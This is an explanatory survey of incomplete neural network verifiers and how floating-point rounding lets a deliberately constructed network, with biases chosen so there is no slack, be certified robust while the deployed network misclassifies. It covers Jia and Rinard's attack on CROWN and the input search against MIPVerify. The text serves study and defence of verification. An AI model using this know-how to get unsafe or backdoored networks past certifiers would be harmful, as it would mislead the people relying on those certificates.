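# Neural networks constructed to make incomplete verifiers return wrong results

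## Incomplete verifiers, rounding, and what the tools of 2017–2019 assumed

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a neural network for every input in some region, whereas ordinary testing tries only a finite number of inputs. Researchers started writing verifiers because image classifiers turned out to be brittle. A change too small for a person to notice can move an image into another class, and the changed image is called an adversarial example. Testing cannot rule out adversarial examples because there are too many possible inputs to try. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image of 784 pixels, the size used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has $2^{784}$ variants even if each pixel may take only two values.

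In theory, a neural network is a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs it stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after almost every operation. The computer that runs the verifier does the same. For most networks the resulting discrepancies are tiny, but someone who chooses the network's weights can make them large enough that the verifier proves a property that the running network violates.

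### The robustness question

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Now fix an image $x_0$, the class $t_0$ that the network gives it, and a small number $\epsilon$. The robustness question is whether every input within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ keeps the class $t_0$. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, write it with a margin, the score of $t_0$ minus the best score among the other classes:

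$$L(x) = y_{t_0}(x) - \max_{i \neq t_0} y_i(x)$$

The network is robust at $x_0$ if $L(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in the region. In their version, the region contains every image whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1 and differ from the corresponding pixels of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$.

A verifier is sound if every "proved" it returns is true. A complete verifier in principle settles every question, by a proof or by a counterexample. An incomplete verifier over-approximates: it computes a set that contains every output the network can produce over the region, and usually some outputs that it cannot. If the margin is positive on the whole set, the network is robust. If it isn't, then either the network really misbehaves somewhere or the set was too generous, and the verifier returns "unknown". (The older papers borrow their vocabulary from bug-finding, where an alarm is the positive result. A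 "false positive" there is a true property that the verifier failed to prove, and a "false negative" is a real violation that it missed.)

People accept "unknown" as an answer because complete verification takes a lot of computation. Most of the work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and return $\max(0, z)$. Finding the smallest input change that alters such a network's classification is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very quickly with the size of the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, can need several hours for a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Their incomplete method, CROWN, handles more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one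 processor core.

### An untrusted network and a certifier

Jia and Rinard distinguish an attacker who can only feed inputs to a fixed network trained by someone else from one who also chooses the network's weights and architecture. The second attacker is plausible when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, as in a system Jia and Rinard describe. The attacker then tries to shape the network so that the verifier misses its bad behaviour. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) expected that a designated authority would one day use verification to certify AI systems. Fooling the verifier would get an unsafe system certified, possibly one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input.

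The attacker in this scenario knows how the verifier works but cannot alter it. A network submitted for verification specifies its structure and weights, but not details such as the order in which each neuron adds its inputs. Zombori and colleagues observe that the network's creator can often control those details later, when the network runs, which may give the attacker another advantage.

A wrong "proved" is much worse for the certifier than an unnecessary "unknown". An "unknown" about a good network annoys an honest submitter, but a wrong "proved" lets the attacker's network through and gives the certifier no reason to look again. The certifier therefore depends on soundness, and incomplete verifiers gave up completeness to stay sound with a manageable amount of computation.

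### Bound propagation and slack

Most incomplete verifiers work by bound propagation. They start from bounds on the input and compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron, layer by layer, until they reach the outputs. How much they remember along the way makes a large difference, and a network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to see it. Let $x$ lie in $[0,1]$ and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1), \quad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

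The hidden neurons are copies of each other, so $y$ is 0 for every $x$. The crudest form of bound propagation stores one interval per neuron. Since $x+1$ lies in $[1,2]$, so do $h_1$ and $h_2$. The difference between two numbers in $[1,2]$ can range from $-1$ to $1$, so the verifier returns $[-1,1]$ as the interval for $y$. This interval is correct but too wide to prove that $y$ stays below 0.5. The distance between a verifier's bound and the true extreme value is called slack, and here it is 1 on each side. It arises because the verifier treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although both depend on the same $x$.

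A more careful verifier represents each neuron as a linear expression in the input. Because $x+1$ is positive over the whole region, both neurons are always active, so each ReLU passes its argument through unchanged. The verifier can then write $h_1 = x+1$ and $h_2 = x+1$, subtract, and get $y = 0$ exactly.

Real networks also contain neurons whose input is negative for some $x$ in the region and positive for others. No single linear expression describes a ReLU there, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$, CROWN uses the line through the ReLU's two end points, $\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$, as the upper bound. The lower bound is a line $az$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues pick $a = 1$ if $u \geq |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which keeps the gap under the curve as small as possible. With $l = -1$ and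 $u = 1$, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the ReLU returns 0. The weights that follow multiply this gap of 0.5. For an always-active neuron, both lines are $z$, and for a neuron whose input is never positive, both are 0.

CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, the verifier replaces each neuron by its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum over the previous layer, with new coefficients that the paper calls equivalent weights. The verifier repeats the step until only the input is left. The maximum of the resulting linear function over the box is its value at $x_0$ plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In the example above, the equivalent weight of $x$ is $1 \cdot 1 -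 1 \cdot 1 = 0$, and the bound is exact. To find a certified radius (the distance around $x_0$ within which, according to the method, the class cannot change), CROWN tries different values of $\epsilon$ by binary search and keeps the largest one for which the proof succeeds.

The running network computes one layer at a time, rounding after each, and never computes an equivalent weight. Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN, the first on an incomplete verifier, was based on this difference.

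DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the same idea. It gives every variable one linear lower bound, one linear upper bound, and constant lower and upper bounds. In their worked example, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in $[-1,1]$. The first hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and a neuron in the next layer adds the two. Both ReLU inputs lie in $[-2,2]$, so plain intervals would allow the total to reach $2 + 2 = 4$. DeepPoly bounds each ReLU from above by half its input plus 1. Adding these bounds gives $\frac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2) + 1 + \frac{1}{2}(x_1-x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2, so keeping linear expressions removes half of the slack. The rest comes from approximating ReLUs whose inputs can be positive or negative.

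The same example shows why a verifier should bound the difference of two scores rather than each score separately. DeepPoly finds that one output lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which output is larger. But the first output equals the second plus a non-negative quantity plus 1. DeepPoly's linear expressions preserve this relation, so bounding the difference proves that the first output is always larger by at least 1.

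DeepZ came out a year before DeepPoly, in the 2018 paper *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* by Singh, Gehr and colleagues. It describes each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables that may take any value in $[-1,1]$. Neurons can share symbols, which records their dependence on the same input. In the first example, $x = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ both become $1.5 + 0.5e_1$ and their difference is 0. (Geometers call the set of points that such expressions describe a zonotope, hence the Z.) When the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain, DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$ and adds a new noise symbol for the position between them. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the lower line is $z/2$, so DeepZ allows the neuron a value of $-0.5$, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number.

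For ReLU networks, DeepZ is nearly equivalent in theory to Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly to CROWN. DeepZ uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, an earlier incomplete verifier and a special case of CROWN, and the two proved the same share of cases on an MNIST network with 610 hidden units. DeepPoly and CROWN choose their lower lines by practically the same rule. The difference within each pair that matters here is how the verifiers handle rounding.

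Slack is normally a nuisance, but it also protects against small numerical errors. If a computed upper bound is 0.3 above the true maximum, an error of $10^{-7}$ in computing the bound is harmless. Always-active neurons add no slack in any of these methods, and whoever chooses the weights and biases decides how many neurons are always active.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers approximate real numbers by floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation: a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits and the 64-bit format has 53. After each operation the machine replaces the exact result by a representable number nearby, normally the nearest one. Barring results that are too large or too close to zero for the format, the outcome of a single addition is

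$$\mathrm{fl}(a+b) = (a+b)(1+\delta), \quad |\delta| \leq u,$$

where $u$ is now the unit roundoff, the largest relative error of one rounded operation. It equals $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit and $2^{-53}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$.

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so larger ones lie further apart. Between 1 and 2, the 32-bit numbers are $2^{-23}$ apart. Between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$ they are 2 apart, so the format cannot store $2^{24}+1$. The threshold $\omega$ (omega) is the smallest positive floating-point number whose next representable neighbour is $\omega + 2$. It is $2^{24}$ in 32-bit and $2^{53}$ in 64-bit arithmetic.

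When a machine computes $\omega + 1 - \omega$ from left to right, it must first round $\omega + 1$, which falls midway between $\omega$ and $\omega + 2$. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which is $\omega$, so subtracting $\omega$ leaves 0. Computing $\omega - \omega$ first and then adding 1 gives 1. The order and grouping of a sum (its summation order) can therefore change the result, which never happens with real numbers. Precision can change it too. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, because the wider format can store $2^{24} + 1$ exactly.

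No single operation here introduces a large error. Rounding $\omega + 1$ to $\omega$ gives a relative error of less than $u$, and the subtraction afterwards is exact. The final result is wrong because the two large numbers cancel and the correct remainder is only as large as the rounding error. The effect doesn't require the exact value $\omega$. In 64-bit arithmetic, $10^{20} + 2020 - 10^{20}$ also evaluates to 0, as Zombori and colleagues mention, because the representable numbers near $10^{20}$ are 16,384 apart and 2020 is rounded away.

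### Three computations under one name

A claim that "the network" is robust could involve at least three computations. The first is the real-valued network, the mathematical function without any rounding. The second is the verifier's own arithmetic, which produces the bounds. The third is the deployed network, which is what a given machine with given software computes, rounding included. Zombori and colleagues complained that earlier work almost always treated the real-valued network as what was being verified, without saying so, although people use the deployed one. Szász and colleagues adopt the term *implementation gap* from a parallel work for the difference between the real-valued and deployed networks.

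A small variation on the earlier network makes the gap visible. Let $x$ lie in $[0.5, 1]$ and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+\omega), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\omega), \quad y = h_1 - h_2,$$

with $\omega = 2^{24}$. Both neurons are always active. A verifier that tracks linear expressions finds $y = x + \omega - \omega = x$, so $y$ is at least 0.5, and it returns "proved" for the statement $y > 0$. For the real-valued network this is correct. Deploy the network in 32-bit arithmetic, however, and $x + \omega$ rounds to $\omega$ for every $x$ in the region, so $y$ is always 0. The proof has no mistake in it, and the statement is false of the network that runs.

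A verifier can go wrong in two ways. Its own rounding may push a bound to the wrong side of the true value, which makes it unsound even for the real-valued network. Or its bounds may be correct for the real-valued network but fail to cover what the deployed network computes. More precision inside the verifier fixes only the first problem. Zombori and colleagues argue that striving for precision is the wrong direction, because deployed networks also round, and a rigorous verifier would have to model that rounding as a non-linearity.

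The arithmetic a deployed network performs also depends on the software and hardware running it. Jia and Rinard examined five ways the PyTorch library can compute a convolution (the sliding weighted sum used in most image classifiers), two for ordinary processors and three for NVIDIA graphics chips, and found that their errors usually behave differently. Parallel hardware may even add the terms of a sum in an order that changes from run to run. A claim that a verifier is "sound for floating-point arithmetic" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the arithmetic, the order of operations, and the machine.

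### What the early tools did about rounding

Most incomplete verifiers of 2017–2019 did not account for rounding error, which was reasonable as long as networks were trained honestly. Zombori and colleagues point out that noise in the learning process and techniques that keep weights small both tend to produce networks that tolerate small numerical errors. Such networks often run well in very low precision, and numerical error had not been much of a practical concern in machine learning.

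CROWN belongs to this majority. Zhang and colleagues wrote it in Python with numpy and numba and used a standard linear-algebra library for the matrix products. This software rounds to the nearest floating-point number, which may lower an upper bound as well as raise it, and their description of the implementation includes no step to correct for this. Their one piece of numerical advice, for sigmoid and tanh neurons, concerns division by a slope close to zero.

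CROWN's theorem is sound for the real-valued network, but the program published in 2018 computes the theorem's formulas with ordinary rounding, so it carries no strict guarantee even for that network. The DeepZ and DeepPoly papers both call Fast-Lin unsound under floating-point arithmetic, and CROWN generalises Fast-Lin without describing any change to the arithmetic. Szász and colleagues nevertheless list CROWN among the methods that deal with floating-point computation and bound the real-valued network correctly, which seems wrong for the 2018 code.

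DeepZ and DeepPoly took rounding seriously, and the technique they used is older than the whole field. In 2004 Miné, in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, was trying to prove that a large avionics program, 132,000 lines of C, would never overflow or divide by zero. One tool for this was outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that an interval never loses the exact value. For an addition:

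$$[a^-, a^+] + [b^-, b^+] = [\,\mathrm{down}(a^- + b^-),\ \mathrm{up}(a^+ + b^+)\,]$$

In 32-bit arithmetic this turns $\omega + 1$ into $[\omega, \omega + 2]$, and subtracting $\omega$ leaves $[0, 2]$, which contains both 0 and 1. The network from the previous section also gives $[0, 2]$, so a verifier that worked this way could not prove $y > 0$ and would correctly return "unknown".

Miné added a warning that mattered later. The analysis may use a less precise format than the program under analysis, but not a more precise one. A verifier that uses higher precision than the network gets tighter bounds, but they don't describe the network as it actually runs. If the same interval computation is run in 64-bit arithmetic, every intermediate value is representable and the result is $[0.5, 1]$, which excludes the 32-bit network's actual output of 0.

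Intervals alone also give bounds that are too loose, as the copied neurons showed, but linear expressions have their own problem. Simplifying $(x+1)-(x+1)$ to 0 requires regrouping terms, which floating-point addition does not permit. Miné solved this by replacing each rounded operation with an exact operation on real numbers plus an explicit interval of possible errors, so that ordinary algebra applies again. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, a later survey, describes this as moving from a deterministic semantics over floating-point numbers to a nondeterministic one over the reals, in which the program has a range of permitted results that includes the true floating-point result.

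Suppose $\langle e_1 \rangle$ and $\langle e_2 \rangle$ are the linear expressions that the analysis has found for two quantities, with intervals as coefficients. Miné's rule for their rounded sum is

$$\langle e_1 \oplus e_2 \rangle = \langle e_1 \rangle + \langle e_2 \rangle + \mathrm{err}\langle e_1 \rangle + \mathrm{err}\langle e_2 \rangle + m\,[-1, 1].$$

The term $\mathrm{err}\langle e \rangle$ is $\langle e \rangle$ with each coefficient replaced by its largest absolute value times $[-2^{-p}, 2^{-p}]$, where $p$ is the number of stored fraction digits in the program's format. For 32-bit numbers $p$ is 23, so the allowed relative error is $2^{-23}$. That is twice the unit roundoff, because the rule has to hold for every rounding direction, not only rounding to nearest. The last term covers results so close to zero that relative error is no longer meaningful, and $m$ is the smallest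 positive number in the format, which is $2^{-149}$ for 32-bit numbers.

Miné's own example adds two 32-bit numbers $Y$ and $Z$, both between 0 and 1. Their expressions are just $Y$ and $Z$ with coefficient 1. The error terms are $[-2^{-23}, 2^{-23}]\,Y$ and $[-2^{-23}, 2^{-23}]\,Z$. Collecting everything gives

$$X = [1-2^{-23},\ 1+2^{-23}]\,(Y+Z) + 2^{-149}\,[-1,1].$$

For example, when $Y = 1$ and $Z = 2^{-24}$, the exact sum, $1 + 2^{-24}$, is midway between two adjacent 32-bit numbers, and the machine returns either $1$ or $1 + 2^{-23}$, depending on the rounding mode. The expression allows everything from just under $1 - 2^{-24}$ to just over $1 + 2^{-23} + 2^{-24}$, which includes both results. Over the whole range of $Y$ and $Z$, the upper bound on $X$ rises from 2 to about $2 + 2^{-22}$, an increase of roughly $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Because the expression now includes the rounding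 error explicitly, the analysis can be run in any number format, provided that it rounds outward and takes $p$ from the program's format.

Singh and colleagues applied this to neural networks. In DeepZ every coefficient of a noise symbol is an interval. The program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds error values as Miné prescribed. It treats the slopes and offsets of the ReLU approximation the same way. The added running time appears modest. In the comparison on the 610-unit network, DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin and proved just as much, but its core was compiled C code, so this is weak evidence of how much time the arithmetic itself takes. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, it proved 97% of its robustness cases in 133 seconds on average. DeepPoly, which combines linear bounds with intervals, was also claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic.

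Jia and Rinard accept that claim for software that computes each neuron as a direct sum of products. They expect that the technique could extend to faster schemes such as Winograd convolution, which rearranges the computation and has larger errors, but note that nobody had studied how well this would work. Szász and colleagues later proved that the bounds from interval analysis and its variants, though sound for the real-valued network, can exclude results that a deployed network can produce.

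Even specialists were unsure at the time which tools had which guarantee. One DeepZ reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS published with the paper, asked for a comparison with other methods that were sound for floating-point arithmetic, and named Reluplex and Planet, two complete verifiers. A few months later, the DeepPoly paper described Reluplex as unsound for floating-point arithmetic. According to Zombori and colleagues, Reluplex's creators had openly considered the issue but still proposed floating-point computation for efficiency. Other tools with a reputation for rigour were not fully reliable either. ReluVal computes interval bounds meant to be reliable, but uses ordinary rounding when computing the coefficients of its linear expressions. Nnenum's developers deliberately gave up strict reliability for speed.

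### Errors that nobody had planned

By 2020 some of these problems had already appeared in practice. Jia and Rinard report, citing two earlier benchmark studies, that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally produced incorrect results on large benchmarks. MIPVerify is a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables and passes it to a commercial solver. Such solvers work directly in floating-point arithmetic. One of the two studies also ran MIPVerify on pruned networks, which have had some connections removed to make them smaller, and got NaN ("not a number"), the code that floating-point hardware returns for undefined operations such as zero divided by zero.

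Unlike a wrong number of ordinary size, a NaN is a visible sign of an error, but the surrounding program can still miss it, depending on how it checks the result. Every comparison of size with a NaN is false, so if the smallest margin is NaN, a program that accepts a network when the margin is greater than 0 will reject it, while a program that rejects a network when the margin is at most 0 will let it pass.

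The reports concern two complete verifiers. They are weak evidence of how often errors occurred, because a user normally discovers a wrong "proved" only by running a second tool or happening to find a counterexample. The errors were also accidental, since the benchmark networks came from training and pruning, and no one had chosen their weights to make a verifier fail.

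## The first network built to mislead an incomplete verifier, 2020–2021

Jia and Rinard posted the first version of their paper in March 2020 and presented the final version, which includes the attack on CROWN, at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021. Earlier in 2021, Zombori and colleagues had published a constructed network that defeats a complete verifier. Most of Jia and Rinard's paper is also about attacking a complete verifier, MIPVerify, on ordinary trained networks that the attacker cannot change. Their attack on MIPVerify did not work on CROWN, and the reason partly explains how they designed the network that did fool CROWN.

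### One trained network, two verifiers

The trained network was a small classifier of MNIST digits, with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 channels) followed by layers of 100 and 10 neurons. Jia and Rinard trained it on deliberately perturbed images. They also added a training penalty for ReLUs that were active for some inputs in a region and inactive for others, because such neurons slow down a complete verifier. The network's provable robustness was 94.63% for pixel changes of up to 0.1.

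Jia and Rinard randomly drew 32 of the test images that MIPVerify had certified. They then adjusted the brightness of each one to bring it as close as they could to the point where MIPVerify would stop certifying it, and called the 32 results quasi-safe images. MIPVerify certified all 64 images only because Jia and Rinard had chosen images that it certified. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the quasi-safe images.

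Borderline images exist for almost any classifier. Let $f(x_0)$ be the smallest margin that the real-valued network has within $\epsilon$ of $x_0$. The network is continuous, so $f$ is too. It is positive at an image that the network classifies robustly and negative at an image of some other class. Between the two images, $f$ therefore passes through arbitrarily small positive values. A binary search over brightness can find such a point with few calls to the verifier, since each call halves the remaining range.

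A little algebra shows why CROWN did better on these images. Call the real-valued network's smallest margin over the region $m$. CROWN reports a lower bound of $m - s + r$, where $s$ is the slack and $r$ is the effect of CROWN's own rounding, counted as positive when it raises the bound. The smallest margin of the deployed network is $m - d$, where $d$ is the effect of rounding in deployment. CROWN wrongly certifies the deployed network if the first quantity is positive and the second is negative, which means

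$$s - r < m < d.$$

Such an $m$ exists only if $s < r + d$, meaning the slack is smaller than the two rounding effects combined. MIPVerify has no slack, so an attacker only needs an image whose margin is smaller than $d$, and the brightness search finds one.

In the trained network, the slack was far too large for this. Rounding moved the network's scores by roughly a millionth in most of the implementations that Jia and Rinard measured. A single uncertain ReLU with an input between $-1$ and 1 already leaves a gap of 0.5, and gaps compound across layers. Zhang (2021), CROWN's lead author, notes in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the two lines around a neuron depend on the bounds already computed for its input. If slack in earlier layers widens those bounds from $[-1,1]$ to $[-2,2]$, the gap at 0 doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the wider bounds carry into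 the next layer. The training penalty had presumably reduced the number of uncertain ReLUs, and CROWN's 29 successes show that the slack was often smaller than an ordinary image's margin, but it was still larger than the margin of every borderline image.

CROWN returned "unknown" for all 32 borderline images, but this doesn't mean that it had detected a rounding problem. Jia and Rinard found violating inputs for at least 7 and at most 16 of the images. For the others, the statement being verified may well have been true and "unknown" unnecessary. CROWN avoided wrong results because it was imprecise, and someone who chooses the network's weights can remove that protection.

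### The search against MIPVerify

The attack on MIPVerify searches for inputs without changing the network. Jia and Rinard first measured the numerical noise in the network's computed scores. They took one MNIST image, changed a single pixel by up to $10^{-6}$, and recorded the largest resulting change in any score. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly. The computed scores fluctuated irregularly, usually by more than the pixel had changed. With Winograd convolution on a GPU, the fluctuations were about 100 times larger than with the other four implementations.

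The attack uses this noise. For each borderline image, Jia and Rinard took the point in the region where the margin is smallest and tried small random changes around it until the running network returned another class. They required the violating input to lie within $\epsilon$ of the borderline image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, because Gurobi, the solver inside MIPVerify, uses 64-bit arithmetic internally. This excludes violations that exist only because the attacker and the solver compute the edge of the region differently.

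They tried 32 MNIST images and 32 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, on each of the five implementations. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the successes, and the other implementations for between 8 and 18 each. Most failures seem to come from the brightness search rather than from a lack of noise. When MIPVerify ran out of time, or its arithmetic differed too much from the implementation's, the "borderline" image could still have a margin as large as 3.7. All 35 cases with a starting margin below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$ succeeded, and in 18 of them the starting point had the wrong class before any random change. The largest margin the search overcame was $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

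An attacker who can only choose inputs must therefore find an image that is barely robust enough to certify. A verifier with substantial slack never certifies such an image, because it returns "unknown" long before the margin gets that small.

### Building a network without slack

For CROWN, Jia and Rinard took the role of the attacker who also supplies the network. Theirs takes a single-channel input of $13 \times 13$ values. A $5 \times 5$ convolution with one output channel comes first, then two fully connected layers of 16 neurons each, then a single neuron $u$. All of these use ReLU, and all the weights are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, as is the input $x_0$ around which CROWN has to verify the network. The final layer returns two scores:

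$$y = [\,u;\ 10^{-7}\,], \quad u = \max(W_u h_u + b_u,\ 0).$$

Here $h_u$ is the output of the second 16-neuron layer, $W_u$ contains the weights from that layer to $u$, and $b_u$ is the bias of $u$. The second class always has the score $10^{-7}$, so the network chooses it while $u$ is 0 and switches to the first class if $u$ rises above $10^{-7}$.

The weights are random, so the whole design is in the biases. Jia and Rinard chose the earlier biases so that every neuron before $u$ is active throughout the region. A large enough bias always achieves this. If a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, its smallest value over the region is

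$$w \cdot x_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|,$$

so any $b$ greater than $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| - w \cdot x_0$ keeps it positive. (The convolution has one output channel and hence one bias, which has to be large enough for every position in the image.) With all its neurons active, the first layer is a linear function of the input, so the attacker can combine its weights with those of the second layer and repeat the calculation there.

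CROWN has to approximate only uncertain ReLUs, and this network has none before $u$, so the slack $s$ is 0. The condition for a wrong certificate then simplifies from $s - r < m < d$ to $-r < m < d$, the same condition as for a complete verifier. CROWN's formulas give the exact answer for the real-valued network, so the attacker can exploit CROWN's arithmetic in the same way as MIPVerify's.

The attacker still has to make $m$ smaller than $d$. With all earlier neurons active, the sum that enters $u$ is a linear function of the input, $W_u h_u(x) = w \cdot x + c$. The vector $w$ contains the equivalent weights, the product of all the weight matrices up to $u$, and $c$ collects the contributions of the earlier biases. The largest value of this function over the region is easy to write down, and Jia and Rinard used its negative as the bias of $u$:

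$$b_u = -\max_x W_u h_u(x) = -\Big(w \cdot x_0 + c + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|\Big).$$

The argument of $u$ then peaks at 0, in the corner of the region where every input value has moved by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum. Everywhere else it is negative. A higher bias would let $u$ become active in the real-valued network, and once $u$ could exceed $10^{-7}$ by CROWN's calculation, CROWN would stop certifying. A lower bias would leave a distance that rounding errors would have to bridge before anything went wrong. With a bias 0.001 lower, for example, errors of a millionth would have no effect. The attacker therefore uses the highest bias that keeps $u$ inactive, which reduces the real-valued network's smallest margin to the second class's score of $10^{-7}$. (He also has to store $b_u$ as a floating-point number, so in practice the peak is very close to 0 rather than exactly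 at it.)

The score $10^{-7}$ has to be positive, because otherwise the two classes would tie whenever $u$ is 0, and small enough for a rounding error to exceed it. Suppose $W_u h_u$ and $b_u$ are both at least 1 in size and the machine adds the bias last. Their sum is then a multiple of $2^{-23}$, the spacing of 32-bit numbers just above 1, so its smallest positive value, about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, exceeds $10^{-7}$. An error of one step upward in the computed $W_u h_u$ is enough to change the class. Jia and Rinard don't report how large this sum was in their network, but the biases that keep the earlier neurons active also tend to make the numbers inside the network larger, which increases rounding errors.

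CROWN proved that every neuron before $u$ is always active and that $u$ is never active. It concluded that the scores are $[0;\ 10^{-7}]$ for the whole region and certified the network.

### Equivalent weights and layer-by-layer execution

In real arithmetic, CROWN's equivalent weights give the same result as running the layers in turn, but in floating-point arithmetic the two results differ slightly. CROWN multiplies weights by weights, while the running network multiplies weights by activations, so their rounding errors differ.

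Jia and Rinard argue that verifiers in general, not just CROWN, need to merge the weights of always-active neurons with those of the following layers to run at a reasonable speed, since each merged neuron leaves one fewer nonlinearity to handle. A verifier that passed plain intervals from layer to layer would follow the running network more closely, but it would bring back the slack seen with the two copied neurons in section 1.

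CROWN computes its equivalent weights once for the whole region, so the errors in those weights are fixed once the attacker has chosen the network and the region. Errors in the running network depend on the activations and change with every input. An attacker can therefore try many nearby inputs and keep the one with the error that most helps the attack.

This is how Jia and Rinard found the violating inputs. They started from the corner where the argument of $u$ peaks,

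$$x_1 = x_0 + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s. Then they applied the random search they had used against MIPVerify. Each step makes a small random change, pushes any value that has left the region back to its edge, and runs the network. The search keeps the change if the margin has fallen. Since $x_1$ is a corner, every permitted change moves away from the peak and lowers the real-valued sum slightly. The search accepts this small loss because the new input also brings a new set of rounding errors, and some of them push the computed sum up by more than the move has cost.

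The search could run for up to 10,000 iterations, more than before, because the input is small and the network therefore takes little compute to run. It found violating inputs for all five PyTorch implementations. The attacker can also multiply both scores by $10^7$ and clip them to the range from $-2$ to 2, which enlarges the error to the scale of ordinary scores. Spreading the factor over several layers hides the extreme constants.

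### The same attack in three-digit arithmetic

A computer that keeps three significant decimal digits makes the discrepancy large enough to follow by hand. Let the input $x$ lie between 1.5 and 1.6, and take a network with one ordinary neuron followed by $u$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.01\,x), \quad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.01\,h - 1.63).$$

The rival class has a constant score of 0.005. The claim to verify is that the rival class wins for every $x$ in the region, meaning that $u$ stays below 0.005. The neuron $h$ is always active, since $1.01\,x$ is at least 1.515, and $u$ is largest at $x = 1.6$.

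The verifier merges the two layers. The exact product of the weights is $1.01 \times 1.01 = 1.0201$, which rounds to 1.02. Multiplying 1.02 by the largest input gives 1.632, which rounds to 1.63. The attacker therefore sets the bias to $-1.63$, so the verifier computes that the argument of $u$ never exceeds 0 and returns "proved".

The deployed network first computes $1.01 \times 1.6 = 1.616$ and rounds it to 1.62. The next multiplication gives $1.01 \times 1.62 = 1.6362$, which rounds to 1.64. After subtracting 1.63, the network has $u = 0.01$, twice the rival's score, and returns the other class.

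| Computation at $x = 1.6$ | Sum entering $u$ | $u$ after the bias | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, merged weight 1.02 | 1.63 | 0 | rival class |
| Real-valued network | 1.63216 | 0.00216 | rival class |
| Deployed network, layer by layer | 1.64 | 0.01 | class of $u$ |

The robustness claim is true of the real-valued network, because 0.00216 is below 0.005. The verifier's intermediate claim that $u$ is never active is false even for that network, but the error is too small to change the robustness result. In the notation used earlier, $s = 0$, $r = 0.00216$, $m = 0.005 - 0.00216 = 0.00284$ and $d = 0.00784$, so $m$ lies between $s - r$ and $d$.

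The verifier's computed margin is only 0.005, so another 0.005 of slack would have prevented the failure by changing the result from "proved" to "unknown". A single uncertain ReLU with an input between $-1$ and 1 has a gap a hundred times that size.

Of the eleven inputs that this format can represent between 1.50 and 1.60, only 1.60 produces the wrong class. At 1.59, the layers give 1.61 and then 1.63, so $u$ is 0. The attack also needs the layers to round to a larger result than the merged weight gives. If the region ended at 1.4 instead, the merged weight would give $1.02 \times 1.4 = 1.428$, rounded to 1.43, and the attacker would set the bias to $-1.43$. But the layers would compute 1.414, rounded to 1.41, and then 1.4241, rounded to 1.42. The deployed sum would be too low, and the network would behave as certified. With one input and two multiplications, an attacker can do little about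 that except choose other weights. Jia and Rinard's network has 169 input values and rounds thousands of times in each run, so a random search has many more combinations to try.

### Whether the verifier and the network need different precisions

Szász and colleagues later objected that the attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions. If so, a certifier could defend against it by running CROWN in the same precision as the deployed network.

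The three-digit example contradicts this as a claim about the mechanism. The verifier and the network both keep three digits throughout, and their results differ only because one multiplies the weights together first, while the other multiplies the input by each weight in turn.

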